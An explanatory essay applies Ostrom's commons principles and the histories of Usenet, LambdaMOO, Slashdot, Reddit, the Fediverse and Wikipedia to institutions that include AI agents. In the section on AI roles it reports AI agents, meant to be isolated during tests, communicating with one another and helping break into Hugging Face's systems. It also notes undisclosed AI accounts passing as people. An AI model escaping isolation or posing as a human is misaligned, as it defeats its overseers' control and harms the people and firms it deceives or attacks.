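# Lessons from self-governing online communities for institutions with AI participants

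## What is a self-governing online community, and why compare it with institutions that include AI?

A self-governing online community is a group of people who meet online and make and enforce their own rules. Someone else may own the servers and set outer limits, but within those limits the members decide which contributions are acceptable, remove the rest, and deal with people who keep breaking the rules. On a platform run by staff, employees or contractors do this work under rules the company wrote.

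Such communities go back to about 1980. Usenet, one of the oldest, is a worldwide set of discussion groups (newsgroups). It has no central owner, and computers copy its messages to one another. LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world that the programmer Pavel Curtis opened at a Xerox research centre in 1990, let its players petition and vote in binding ballots. Slashdot, a technology news site founded in 1997, gives ordinary readers a few points at a time to raise or lower the scores of other people's comments. Volunteers have written the encyclopedia Wikipedia since 2001. They choose their own moderators, called administrators, and the larger language editions have a committee that works much like a court. Reddit is a company-owned site with thousands of forums (subreddits), most of them run by unpaid moderators. Open-source software projects publish their code for anyone to use and change,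 while a group of maintainers decides which changes go into the official version.

Self-governing communities are harder to distinguish from staffed platforms than the definition suggests. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes them by who can change the rules. In a firm the owner can, under a regulator this is set by statute, and in a commons most of the people who live under the rules can take part. Reddit only partly qualifies as a commons, because the company can overrule moderators and most forums never ask ordinary users to vote. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) describes "implicit feudalism" across online communities, in which administrators can silence and remove users, often without anyone else's approval. Self-government therefore doesn't guarantee good government. On the Croatian Wikipedia, for example, a small group took control.

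### Ostrom's eight principles

Much of the theory applied to these communities comes from studies of farmers and fishers. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share an open pasture will ruin it, because each gets the whole benefit of an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage. Many economists and policy analysts concluded that only private ownership or government control could prevent this. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) described shared resources that had survived without either, some for centuries, including irrigation canals in Spain and the Philippines, mountain pastures in Switzerland, and village forests in Japan.

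These cases are harder to explain than they look, because good rules benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to write them. Each user therefore has a reason to leave the writing, and likewise the policing, to somebody else. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom called these the second and third levels of the dilemma, and pointed out that conventional theory gives no reason to expect people to solve them, since it says they can't solve the first. Yet some users, though by no means all, do solve them.

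Part of Ostrom's explanation is that people cooperate conditionally, following a burdensome rule as long as they believe most others follow it too. Monitoring therefore both deters cheating and reassures people that they are not being fools to comply. A well-made rule can make monitoring almost effortless. When farmers take turns using irrigation water, for example, the next in line waits nearby for the current one to finish, so each can catch the other cheating without any special effort.

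She drew eight "design principles" from the surviving cases. The table below gives an example of each from farming (middle column) and online life (right column).

| Principle | Among farmers | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A Philippine irrigation society issues a fixed number of shares, each with a vote and a right to land | A private subreddit admits only people its moderators approve |
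| Rules that fit local conditions | Alicante, which has a dam, auctions water; nearby Valencia supplies farmers in a set order | Many Usenet newsgroups write their own file of frequently asked questions |
| Collective choice: most people under the rules can help change them | Alicante's farmers vote in a yearly assembly, if they own enough land | LambdaMOO's players vote on petitions |
| Monitoring by members, or by people who answer to them | The next irrigator watches the current one | Wikipedia editors keep watchlists that show every change to a page |
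| Graduated sanctions, mild at first | A first offence costs surprisingly little | Wikipedia administrators usually warn before they block, and block briefly before they block for long |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Valencia's irrigators hold a weekly water court | Two Wikipedia editors can ask an uninvolved one for a third opinion |
| Outside authorities respect the right to organise | A bad case: the Crown took Alicante's dam in 1739 and kept it for a century | Reddit lets moderators write their forum's own rules under the site-wide ones |
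| Nested layers, for larger systems | Nine Philippine societies rebuild one dam together and keep separate finances | Each language edition of Wikipedia runs its own affairs under a few common policies |

Ostrom called the list of principles "quite speculative" and declined to call them necessary conditions. Later work suggests that successful cases tend to have most of the principles but need not have all of them, according to ASU News' *Learning how to share* (2016).

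The same research found that people can govern a resource without fully owning it, which matters online because members almost never own the servers. Ostrom and her colleague Edella Schlager split property into five rights, which are to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others and to sell. Ostrom recounts in the volume by Ingram and Hong that fishers who held only the first three could organise themselves, and that the right to exclude outsiders helped further. The right to sell mattered much less than economists had supposed. Reddit's moderators can manage a forum and exclude people from it but can't sell it, and on this evidence, lacking the right to sell should not by itself stop them from governing. The company's power to take back their other rights should worry them more.

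### Usenet as a commons of attention

The sociologists Kollock and Smith applied the principles to Usenet one by one in *Managing the Virtual Commons* (1994), a chapter published in print in 1996. At the time, Usenet had roughly 4,500 newsgroups and two million participants. People could use up its "bandwidth", by which users meant both the network's capacity to carry messages and readers' capacity to attend to them. Readers' attention is the more interesting commons. A person needs only a few seconds to post a pyramid scheme to twenty unrelated groups, but the post takes a little attention from everybody.

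Kollock and Smith found several ways to free-ride on this resource. People posted at needless length, wandered off topic, or were rude while others held back. Some asked questions but never answered any, which used up little of the resource but left the group with nothing to read. In the usual theory, free-riding gets worse as a group grows, because the harm from each offence is spread over more people and the offender is harder to spot. This was only partly true on Usenet, where every reader of a newsgroup saw every post, whatever the group's size, and anyone could look up what somebody had written for at least a few weeks.

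So monitoring was cheap, cheaper than in any village. Most of the other principles fared badly:

- Boundaries were weak. A newsgroup's name attracted the interested and put off the rest, but almost anyone could post. A reader could put a nuisance into a personal "kill file" that hid that person's messages, and would still see everyone else's replies to them.
- Local rules existed, in the files of frequently asked questions, but not every group had one, newcomers often skipped them, and they contained no procedure for dealing with violations.
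- Sanctions came down to insults, parody and advice. An institution could cancel somebody's computer account, but this happened rarely and the person could usually get back in by another route.
- There was no court. Most quarrels ended when the participants wore themselves out.

Usenet's only important formal, enforceable institution was the moderated newsgroup, where a volunteer approved each message before it went out. Moderation worked where someone would put in the hours and the group would accept a gatekeeper, but most groups lacked one or the other. Kollock and Smith proposed letting members vote to add offenders to a community kill file, which did not yet exist on Usenet. They thought it "somewhat amazing" that cooperation happened at all. Usenet later declined, and *The Internet Is a Semicommons* (2010) considers the role of boundary-setting in its failure and in the success of e-mail.

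### Exit and voice

Ostrom's principles describe an institution that works. To explain what members do when it stops working, most writers turn to the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means that customers stop buying or members leave, and voice means that they stay and tell the management or another authority what is wrong. Loyalty affects the choice, since members who feel attached to a place will put up with more and argue for longer before leaving. People who believe they have real influence tend to become attached, so listening to them is in an organisation's own interest. Hirschman offered no formula for the right mix of exit and voice, and warned that any mix was likely to be unstable.

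Frey and Schneider examine what changes online, where leaving a group takes one click. Members who want a replacement can often set one up for free. With open-source software, they can use a single command to fork the project, which means copying all of its code to start a rival version. The hard part is persuading other people to join them. Voice has also become easier, at least when it only means saying things. Frey and Schneider call this affective voice and contrast it with effective voice, which is binding: "if affective voice is the debate, effective voice is the vote." Online communities have a lot of debate and few votes. Pressure can still work without a formal channel, but it took a coordinated revolt for Reddit's moderators to bring down the company's chief executive.

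### Four roles for AI

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it running. In an institution, AI can be a human member's private tool, a disclosed member, an undisclosed member, or a moderator or judge.

If a Wikipedia editor has a language model draft a paragraph, then checks it and posts it under her own name, she is using the model as a private tool. The community can still treat her as the author and hold her accountable for mistakes. Whether this remains true depends on how much she leaves to the model. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that agents with little autonomy form a society of their operators, not of agents. Their example is trading algorithms, which interact constantly under strict rules but only carry out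 strategies that firms designed in advance. An operator who stops reading what her agent posts has made it more like a member of the community, perhaps without noticing.

A disclosed AI member has its own account, and the other members know that a machine runs it. AI agents have edited Wikipedia, for instance. Disclosure lets a community write rules for the account, such as how fast it may work and whom to contact when it goes wrong. An undisclosed member may post the same text while everybody takes it for a person. This harms whatever depends on knowing who is speaking. Members give the account the trust they would give a human newcomer, and ten accounts that agree may have a single operator.

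An AI system acting as a moderator or judge removes contributions, restricts members or rules on disputes. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) cites two scientific publishing ventures, Agents4Science and aiXiv, in which agents already act as both authors and reviewers. It also points out that agents running on the same underlying model can share its systematic errors, so a unanimous verdict from several of them may be little more reliable than a verdict from one. Human panels have this problem in a much milder form.

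### The case for the comparison, and the main objection

Online communities are a closer model for a population of AI agents than a Swiss alpine village is. Their members are mostly strangers, and many use pseudonyms. As early as 1994, Kollock and Smith described services that replaced a message sender's identity with a made-up one. Joining takes little effort. Some communities also have long experience with automation: Wikipedia's editors have worked for two decades alongside scripted bots, programs that follow fixed rules their programmers wrote. If easy entry and uncertain identity cause an institution to fail, these communities should show how that happens among people.

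AI agents also seem to need institutions, or to improvise them. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated during cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

Some theoretical work supports applying Ostrom's principles to institutions that include AI. Pitt and colleagues showed in 2012 that programmers can state the principles as formal axioms and build them into societies of software agents, according to *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026). Machines can therefore run such rules, but this doesn't show whether agents built on language models would respect them. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, is more hopeful and treats the principles as "alignment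 operators", meaning arrangements that change the payoffs of an interaction so that cooperation becomes the better choice for both people and AI agents. This is also a theoretical model, and the effect has not yet been observed.

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) raises the main objection. Ruan starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Dividing each of these functions into four gives a grid of sixteen institutions. Ostrom's eight principles cover eight of the sixteen institutions, but none of the four concerned with preserving values. Ruan argues that Ostrom could take shared values for granted because the villagers she studied already had them. A society of AI agents can't assume shared values, so it would have to produce them and keep checking that they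 hold.

Some of this is probably an artefact of the grid. Ruan calls the grid an interpretive heuristic and accepts that another framework would reveal other gaps. But Ostrom's own account of her cases supports the objection. The populations had stayed stable for generations. People had a common past, expected their grandchildren to farm the same plots, and were not sharply divided by wealth or ethnicity. She also insisted, though, that reputation and shared norms were not enough to sustain cooperation. If they had been, the villagers would not have needed to spend resources on guards and fines, as they did in every long-lived case.

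Törnberg raises a related doubt, which is more about continuity than values. Human institutions depend on persistent identity, reputation and reciprocity. A farmer who steals water has to face the same neighbours next season, whereas an operator can delete an agent and start a fresh copy, or change its instructions overnight. The two doubts call for different remedies. If agents lack values, somebody has to instil them and test for them, but a lack of continuity requires the institution to hold an identifiable operator accountable. Törnberg recommends this, along with records of what each agent did and which model it ran on.

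Usenet doesn't fit neatly into either position. Its members didn't share a village, yet they cooperated, though unevenly, through more than a decade of very fast growth. They were also human, and most of them posted from an address that others could recognise the next day. Törnberg treats the effect of institutional rules on agents as an empirical question, and proposes to study it by putting matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing what they do.

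## How do communities write rules and catch violations?

Founders of online communities need rules within days, whereas Swiss villagers had generations to adjust the rules for their mountain pastures. These founders have usually never written rules before and tend to take them from somebody else. In *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 community leaders about how they arrived at their rules. Nine ran subreddits, and 14 ran wikis on Fandom, a site that hosts fan-written encyclopedias about subjects such as television series and games. The other 17 ran servers in the Fediverse, a network of independent sites that exchange posts and look much like Twitter.

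### Copying, trouble and the host platform

Few of these leaders had rules in mind when they started. One, a lawyer who ran a server for a region of the United States, compared writing rules to drafting a contract, where you read other people's documents to learn which problems they ran into and end up "copying the good stuff". Some Fediverse leaders copied all the rules of mastodon.social, the largest server, and never changed a word.

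Administrators of new Fediverse servers had a reason besides convenience to copy rules. One server's administrator can block another server, which stops their users from interacting. Newcomers expected established administrators to judge them by their rules, so they wrote the rules partly for outsiders to read. Subreddits and Fandom wikis can't block each other, and their leaders didn't describe copying rules just to look respectable. They used other communities' rules as a first draft and then often changed them to stand apart from a neighbour. One moderator ran two question-and-answer forums and kept the first strict and the second loose, which gave each a reason to exist. Copying is probably less common in general than these interviews suggest, because Kiene and colleagues deliberately picked communities whose rules resembled those of others.

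After a community's founding, most new rules were responses to problems. On a server for musicians, local artists promoted themselves so much that they crowded out conversation, and the administrator added a rule against self-promotion. Moderators of one subreddit responded to a flood of near-identical posts about COVID-19 by confining the subject to a single thread. In a forum whose members exchange goods by mail, the leaders had made no rules against scams. Some core members pushed the leaders out, won a community-wide vote to replace them, and began to require verification photographs. Decline can also prompt moderators to reconsider rules. When a television series ended, the moderators of its subreddit discussed whether to allow memes and fan fiction. Sometimes practice changes before the written rules do. One moderator described rewriting a whole set of rules to match how the team had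 been applying them.

Host platforms also set some of the rules. Fandom automatically generates default rules for every new wiki, as Kiene shows in *Identity, Legitimacy, and Voice* (2024), and both Fandom and Reddit hold their communities to site-wide policies. Kiene and colleagues suspect this is why leaders on those two sites worry less about seeming legitimate, since the platform already guarantees a minimum.

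Ordinary members seldom make the rules. Most Fediverse administrators, who pay for their servers, made them alone, and on Fandom a few senior members did. Some subreddit moderators ran surveys and polls, partly because they feared that their best contributors would otherwise leave. But none of the communities had a mechanism that obliged leaders to do what members wanted, so members had plenty of what Frey and Schneider call affective voice, the ability to express their views, and little effective voice, the power to change what happens. Leaders also admitted to leaving known problems alone for lack of time. Kiene and colleagues interviewed only leaders, who may well have admitted to less than their members would have reported.

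### Larger communities have more rules

Most Fediverse communities run on Mastodon, software that lets an administrator publish a numbered list of rules. Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026), in *Federating Governance*, collected 28,910 rules from 6,660 Mastodon servers, the smallest with one user and the largest with over two million. They left out mastodon.social as atypical. For each tenfold increase in users, a server has 34% more rules, and its rules have 53% more words and cover 23% more topics. Larger servers' rules are also harder to read, although these servers have the most newcomers who need to understand them. With each tenfold increase in users, the rules' score on a standard 100-point readability scale falls by about eight points, enough to move a text from "standard" to "fairly difficult".

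Rules on small and large servers alike are mainly about hate speech, harassment and illegal content. A language model sorted the rules into topics and agreed with human coders 76% of the time, so the finer distinctions are unreliable. Servers with ten times as many connections to other servers had only 9% more rules. This seems at odds with the administrators who copied rules to reassure neighbouring servers. But if most founders copy from the same few sources at the start, that copying won't show up as a link between later connections and the number of rules, and we would expect similar topics everywhere.

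The figures compare servers at one moment and don't track them as they grow. Muralidharan and colleagues could recover older versions of the rules for only 60 servers. Eleven of those changed their rules between October 2022 and January 2023, when many people were moving over from Twitter. So it is unclear whether servers add rules as they grow or whether founders who hope for a large server start with a longer list.

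In *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, Frey and Sumner (2018) asked whether more rules help. They studied Minecraft, a video game in which players build things in a shared world, often on servers run by unpaid amateurs. The game comes with almost no rules, so administrators add them by installing plugins, small programs that enforce rules automatically. One plugin gives players private storage that others can't steal from, and another keeps a public history of every object. Frey and Sumner contacted about 370,000 servers several times a day for two years. They ended up with 5,216 that had lasted at least a month, reported which plugins they used, and weren't large professional operations.

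The study measured a server's success by its core group, the players who came back at least once a week for four weeks in a row, and compared it with the number of players the administrator had planned for. Most servers failed. Only 35% of administrators ever gathered a core group larger than themselves, and fewer than 5% got beyond four people. Servers planned for more players had more plugins. Among these larger servers, those with more plugins also tended to have larger core groups, but there was no clear link across servers in general. The range of problems the plugins covered showed the same pattern, but this effect disappeared when the analysis included all the measures together.

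Frey and Sumner acknowledge that the direction of cause is uncertain. A growing core group may prompt an administrator to install more plugins, or an energetic administrator may produce both. Larger servers also relied more on plugins that strengthen the administrator, and Frey and Sumner suggest that players, who can leave easily, prefer a strong one. This suggestion needs more caution, because servers that relied more heavily on these plugins were not significantly more successful. A single administrator makes all the decisions by default, so many of these servers are self-governing only in the sense that no company runs them.

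### Appointed volunteers

Software can't prevent rudeness or off-topic talk the way a plugin can prevent theft, so somebody has to notice when they happen. In 2005 the *Los Angeles Times* used Wikipedia's software to let readers edit an editorial on the Iraq War. It went online on a Friday, and by Sunday vandals had filled it with obscenities and pornography. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Virtues of Moderation*, attributes the failure to a lack of moderation, which he defines broadly as everything that structures participation so that people cooperate and don't abuse one another.

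The simplest way to catch violations is to appoint somebody to read every message before it goes out, as Usenet's moderated newsgroups did. This kept bad messages from readers, but it also delayed good ones until a volunteer had reviewed them. Lampe and Resnick, in *Slash(dot) and Burn* (2004), point out that even a small team can't keep up with a large conversation, and that a gatekeeper may have more power than the other participants are comfortable with.

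On Reddit, a post normally appears before any moderator reviews it. Readers who object can report it, which places it in a queue for the moderators. A moderator then approves or removes the post and may ban its author, who can protest through Modmail, the moderators' shared inbox. A scripted bot called AutoModerator handles some violations before any person looks at them. This method doesn't delay harmless posts, and readers help find violations, but some readers will see a bad post before it is removed.

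Ostrom's principles require monitors to answer to the members. Reddit keeps the record members would need to hold moderators accountable, a log of who removed what and when that moderators can't alter, but by default only that subreddit's moderators can read it. Some moderator teams use a bot to publish their logs. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, found 84 active subreddits that did so, on a site with thousands.

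### Slashdot: spreading the work among readers

Slashdot couldn't have appointed enough people. In 2003 it had about a third of a million visitors a day, and a typical news story drew 257 comments, most of them within hours. It also allowed anonymous comments as a matter of principle and deleted nothing. Its solution was to let readers rate comments and to hide the ones with low scores:

1. Every comment starts with a score. An anonymous comment gets 0 and most others get 1. Users with an especially good or bad reputation, which Slashdot calls karma, start higher or lower. The full range is from −1 to 5.
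2. The software gives users with high karma five points to spend within three days. It ties the number of points to the number of comments, so points stay scarce and can't lift every comment to the top.
3. A user spends a point by choosing a label for a comment. "Insightful" or "Funny" raises the score by one, and "Troll" or "Offtopic" lowers it by one.
4. Readers see only what clears a threshold. By default this is 1 for a comment that starts a thread and 4 for a reply, but readers can change it.
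5. Other users check the ratings, a step known as meta-moderation. They see the comment and the label and mark the rating as fair or unfair. People whose ratings often come out as unfair lose their chance of getting more points.

Slashdot used the name "moderators" for people with points to spend on rating comments. Each had very little power, and they couldn't remove anything or restrict anybody. Lampe and Resnick analysed the site's records for two months in the summer of 2003 and counted 24,069 people who had rated at least one comment, with a median of seven ratings each. Slashdot's paid editors had unlimited points but gave only 2.4% of the ratings. Nearly 8,000 of the raters posted no comments in those months, so people who otherwise only read were doing useful work for the site.

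The raters mostly agreed about what was good. Users who checked ratings called 92% of them fair. The figure was 94% for ratings that raised a score but 77% for those that lowered one, which mattered more to the person being rated. Only about 2% of raters received mostly unfavorable checks. This is good evidence that Slashdot's regulars shared a standard, though it doesn't show that an outsider would have found the standard reasonable.

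Speed was a bigger problem. Half of the comments on a typical story had arrived within three hours, but more than 40% of the comments that eventually reached a score of 4 took longer than that to get there. Many readers had presumably moved on by then. Bad comments sank faster. Half of those that raters pushed down to 0 or below got there within 28 minutes. One reason is that it takes two to five separate people to raise a comment to 4, but often only one to lower it to 0.

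Unfair ratings tended to go uncorrected. A finding of unfairness counts against the rater but doesn't restore the comment's score, which changes only if another rater rates the comment. Among ratings found unfair in at least two thirds of checks, other raters reversed only 34% of those that had raised a score and 40% of those that had lowered one. Raters could use the same filters as everyone else, so a comment with a low score was hidden from many of the people who could have raised it. They reversed 57% of the unfair downgrades for comments with a score of 4, but only 25% for comments at −1. Raters also rated 59% of the earliest fifth of comments on a story but only 7% of the last fifth, and late comments remained at a disadvantage when Lampe and Resnick controlled for length, anonymity and the author's karma.

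If Slashdot gave the first raters more weight, good comments would rise sooner, but a single hasty rater could do more damage. Lampe and Resnick preferred to show raters the comments that too few of them had looked at. That would require somewhat more effort from volunteers, and Slashdot had been careful to ask for almost none.

### Telling newcomers the rules

Everyone would have less work if people knew the rules before they posted. But newcomers to Usenet often skipped the files written for them, and some moderators fear that a prominent list of rules discourages people from taking part or even suggests ways to misbehave. Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, describes an experiment that tested how posting rules affects behavior. It was run with the moderators of r/science, a subreddit that then had 13.5 million subscribers.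 A scientific journal published the final results in 2019.

For 29 days in August and September 2016, a program placed a message at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The message, reproduced in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and added, "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." The moderators changed the forum's code to hide which discussions had the message, because knowing might have affected what they removed. The published analysis covers 2,190 discussions of journal articles, with 62,457 comments, 18,264 of them from people who had not commented there before.

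Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules, and the message raised this by about eight percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average, so the fear that rules drive people away was wrong here.

However, the message may have increased moderators' work. Suppose a discussion without the message attracts 100 comments from newcomers, of which about 48 break the rules. If both average effects apply, the same discussion with the message attracts 170, of which about 66 break the rules. In a first analysis of the data, Matias (2016) similarly found that the message increased total comment removals, including those by AutoModerator, by 36% in ordinary discussions. That analysis also covered 24 sessions in which readers put questions to a scientist. In those sessions, posting the rules reduced the number of comments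 from newcomers by about 65%. The reason is unclear because there were so few sessions and their message was longer and gave different instructions.

Matias also couldn't observe people who read a discussion and stayed silent. The message may have made the same people behave better, or it may have attracted politer ones. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the method elsewhere, though hardly to a moderator. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven kinds of message, including reminders of social norms and appeals to empathy or reputation, on 4,081 people using an imitation social media feed. None of the messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. The message on r/science may have worked better because it named particular offences and mentioned 1,200 people who were there to act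 on them.

### Unpaid hours

Those 1,200 volunteers reviewed tens of thousands of comments a week. To estimate how much time such work takes across Reddit, Li and colleagues obtained the private moderation logs of 126 subreddits, covering 142 days on average. Excluding bots, the logs contained more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people. The logs record only when each action ended. If the same moderator's previous action had ended no more than a minute earlier, the researchers counted the time between the two as the action's duration. Otherwise, they assumed the action took as long as that moderator usually spent on that type of action.

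Extrapolating this to the whole site gives at least 466 hours of work a day in 2020. At 20 dollars an hour, the median rate that American freelancers asked for similar work, Reddit received labour worth 3.4 million dollars a year, or about 3% of its 2019 revenue. The estimate depends heavily on whose rate is used. Freelancers in the Philippines, where many large platforms find their paid moderators, asked for a median of six dollars an hour, which would lower the total to about one million dollars.

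These hours are a minimum, because the logs leave out answering Modmail, discussing difficult cases with other moderators, and reading discussions in which nothing is wrong. Counting only what the public can see leaves out far more, and Li, Hecht and Chancellor show in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022) that it drastically underestimates the work. The work is also very unevenly spread. The median moderator in the sample spent ten seconds a day on logged actions, while the busiest tenth spent between 3 and 40 minutes a day and did 68% of the total. A subreddit with a long list of moderators may therefore depend on two or three of them.

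Reddit and Slashdot can manage with such small contributions because people write slowly. Most actions in Reddit's logs took less than a minute, and writing a comment often takes longer, so a modest number of willing readers can keep up with many more writers. Slashdot's raters didn't need to look closely at every comment, and 72% of comments never received a rating. But this depends on how fast each participant can post. An account that posted every ten seconds would keep six moderators busy if each post took a minute to review. It would produce about 8,600 comments a day, more than all of Slashdot's users together wrote on an average day in the summer of 2003.

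## How do communities settle disputes and punish members?

Slashdot's readers could hide a comment, but they couldn't do anything to the person who wrote it. Most communities eventually want to punish somebody. They then need a way to decide whether the person did anything wrong and how severe the punishment should be, and someone with the technical power to carry it out. LambdaMOO's players built such a system in 1993 but had lost control of it by 1996, while English Wikipedia's has lasted more than two decades.

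### LambdaMOO: from wizards to arbitrators and back

LambdaMOO's players typed commands to move their characters through the rooms of a large house, and everyone in a room could read what the others said and did. A few master programmers, called wizards, kept the software running. For the first two years they also settled quarrels and occasionally deleted a player's character for incorrigible behaviour.

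By the end of 1992, more than 800 people from almost 30 countries were connecting to LambdaMOO each week, and the wizards no longer wanted to settle their disputes. In a memo titled "LambdaMOO Takes a New Direction", Pavel Curtis announced that the wizards were leaving the "discipline/manners/arbitration business" and would act only as technicians. Jennifer Mnookin quotes the memo at length in a chapter of Ludlow's *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias* (2001), and Stivale's *help manners* (1997) dates it to 9 December. The players now had to govern themselves, but for several months they set up no system for doing so.

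One Monday night in March 1993, a character called Mr. Bungle used a "voodoo doll", a program that displayed actions under other characters' names without their users' consent. In the crowded living room, he made several of them appear to perform sexual and violent acts on him, one another and themselves. Other players threw him out, but the program also worked from a distance, and he continued until somebody locked his character in a virtual cage. Julian Dibbell's *A Rape in Cyberspace* (Village Voice, 1993) made the case famous. One victim, a woman in Seattle who played a character called legba, told Dibbell she was in tears as she wrote to the other players about it the next evening.

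She asked the wizards to "toad" Mr. Bungle, which on LambdaMOO meant erasing both the character and the account. Within a day, about 50 players had supported her and about a dozen had objected. But only a wizard could issue the command, and the wizards had just promised not to make such decisions. Some players pointed out that no rule forbade what Mr. Bungle had done, and wanted to write rules and elect officials first. Others wanted the wizards back in charge. A third group thought players should protect themselves with a command that hid an offender's text from their own screens. This command had the same weakness as Usenet's kill files, because it would have hidden the assault from the victims but not from everybody else in the room.

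Three days after the assault, about 30 players met online in their first attempt at self-government and argued for almost three hours. Mr. Bungle turned up and told them the assault had been a psychological exercise with no consequences for his real life. The meeting ended without a decision. JoeFeedback, a wizard who had said little during the meeting, then deleted Mr. Bungle's account on his own authority, although the wizards had given up making decisions of that kind.

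When Curtis returned, he imposed a system of petitions and ballots without asking the players. Any player whose character was at least 30 days old could start a petition. After ten people had signed it, a wizard checked that it was precise, technically feasible and lawful, but could not reject it for being a bad idea. If it then gained enough further signatures, it went to a two-week vote, where it needed twice as many votes in favour as against. By February 1996 the players had passed 44 ballots, according to Mnookin, although only about a fifth of those eligible usually voted. This was effective voice in Frey and Schneider's sense, because the wizards had promised to carry out the results.

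One of these ballots created an arbitration system. Any player could bring a case against any other, and the two chose an arbitrator from a list of volunteers or had one assigned at random. Anyone could comment on the case on a public mailing list. The arbitrator could order almost anything within LambdaMOO, from a smaller allowance of disk space to permanent deletion. The other arbitrators could vote to overturn the decision.

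The public discussion often changed the outcome. A player called lucifuge2 kept moving other people's characters, without permission, to unpleasant places such as "Hell". The arbitrator first planned to reveal information about where he was connecting from, but after hearing objections accepted a two-month "time out" instead. Under this punishment, modelled on a four-year-old's day care, lucifuge2 could talk to people but do little else. In another case against him, the discussion changed the punishment from temporary banishment to permanent expulsion.

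However, arbitrators could only decide individual cases. They couldn't make general rules or set precedents, so players repeated the same arguments about free speech and harassment in case after case. A ballot to define virtual rape and recommend expulsion for it might have settled some of these arguments, but it received 541 votes in favour and 379 against, well short of the two-to-one majority it needed.

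Players also learned to exploit the procedure. In 1994 a player called SamIAm was suspended for six months in a case where the arbitrator kept the accusers' names and the exact charges secret. One accuser had also complained to the administrators of SamIAm's workplace computer system, who made him give up LambdaMOO altogether. Stivale, who discloses that he knew SamIAm, calls this an abuse of the process, although a wizard later denied that there had been any secret procedure. The next year a newcomer called Tchinek filed a case against every arbitrator and then withdrew them all. To prevent bias, arbitrators could not judge anyone they had been in a dispute with, so nobody could hear complaints against Tchinek until the wizards changed the software.

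By then almost everybody disliked the arbitration system, but some wanted to replace it with a stronger legal system and others wanted to get rid of law altogether. A proposal for a kind of supreme court won a majority but not the required two to one, and so did a bill of rights. On 16 May 1996 the wizards announced that they would again make social decisions, and that they could veto both ballots and arbitrators' rulings. They gave several reasons:

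- They had found it impossible to separate technical decisions from social ones.
- Players harassed them each time they failed to keep the two apart, and no institution had managed to stop this.
- LambdaMOO ran on one machine in one place, subject to ordinary law, so somebody would always be responsible for it.

The players approved the change by 321 votes to 111, with 272 abstentions. Some saw little point in voting on something the wizards had already decided. But most players evidently preferred a community under the wizards to none. The wizards had also promised to close LambdaMOO if a simple majority asked for it, and in March 1997 players voted against closing it by 1,406 to 95.

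The high threshold for change is partly to blame. It protected minorities, but it also kept in place a court system that hardly anyone defended. The wizards' last reason is harder to solve through better design, because ballots were binding only as long as the people who controlled the machine chose to honour them. Reddit's moderators depend on the company in the same way.

### Wikipedia's ladder

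On LambdaMOO a player could go straight to arbitration. English Wikipedia makes it the last resort, and Ross (2014), in *Your Day in 'Wiki-Court'*, describes a series of progressively more involved procedures that come before it:

1. **Talk page.** Every article has a page for discussing it. Editors who disagree are supposed to reach a consensus there instead of repeatedly reversing each other's changes, which Wikipedians call edit warring.
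2. **Outside opinions.** Two editors who are stuck can ask an uninvolved volunteer for a third opinion. A request for comment invites a wider group to join the discussion.
3. **Noticeboards.** Editors can report a problem on a public page and ask uninvolved people to help. If somebody has broken the rules of conduct, an administrator can block them.
4. **Arbitration Committee.** The committee takes serious disputes about conduct that nobody has managed to resolve by other means, and its decisions are binding.

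*Wikitruth Through Wikiorder* (Hoffman and Mehra, 2009) also describes a formal mediation stage in Wikipedia's dispute process at the time. Both sides had to agree to mediation and either could leave, so it did little to resolve the most bitter disputes.

One of their examples went through most of these stages. Charles Darwin and Abraham Lincoln were both born on 12 February 1809, and editors disagreed about whether Darwin's article should mention it. They held two polls, asked for outside comments, requested mediation, and finally submitted more than 30,000 words of evidence to the Arbitration Committee. The committee banned two editors for a month for failing to cooperate with others, and barred one of them from editing the articles on Darwin and Lincoln. It did not decide whether the shared birthday belonged in the article, so the remaining editors could continue to debate it.

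Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee judges how editors behave and deliberately leaves the content of articles to the community. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales decided to create it in 2003, when edit warring had become severe. It now has fifteen members, according to Grisel's *Canceling Disputes* (2023). Editors elect some of them each December, for terms of one to three years. Anyone can request a case, but the committee first checks that the parties have tried other ways to settle the dispute. When Hoffman and Mehra studied the committee, accepting a case also required either a majority of the arbitrators or at least four more votes to accept than to decline.

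The parties and anyone else interested then submit written statements. The committee's decision sets out the principles that apply, what each person did and what should happen to them, and the arbitrators vote on each point separately. Past decisions don't bind them. The published votes are nearly always lopsided, partly because the arbitrators work out their differences in private beforehand.

The mildest remedies are warnings and admonishments, which put the committee's disapproval on record. An interaction ban bars editors from contact with each other, and a topic ban bars an editor from one subject. A site ban covers all of Wikipedia, for a fixed period or indefinitely. The committee can also overturn an administrator's decision or remove an administrator from office. In a dispute about renaming the article on Chelsea Manning, for example, it barred five editors from all pages relating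 to transgender rights. It admonished a sixth person and restricted their use of administrator tools.

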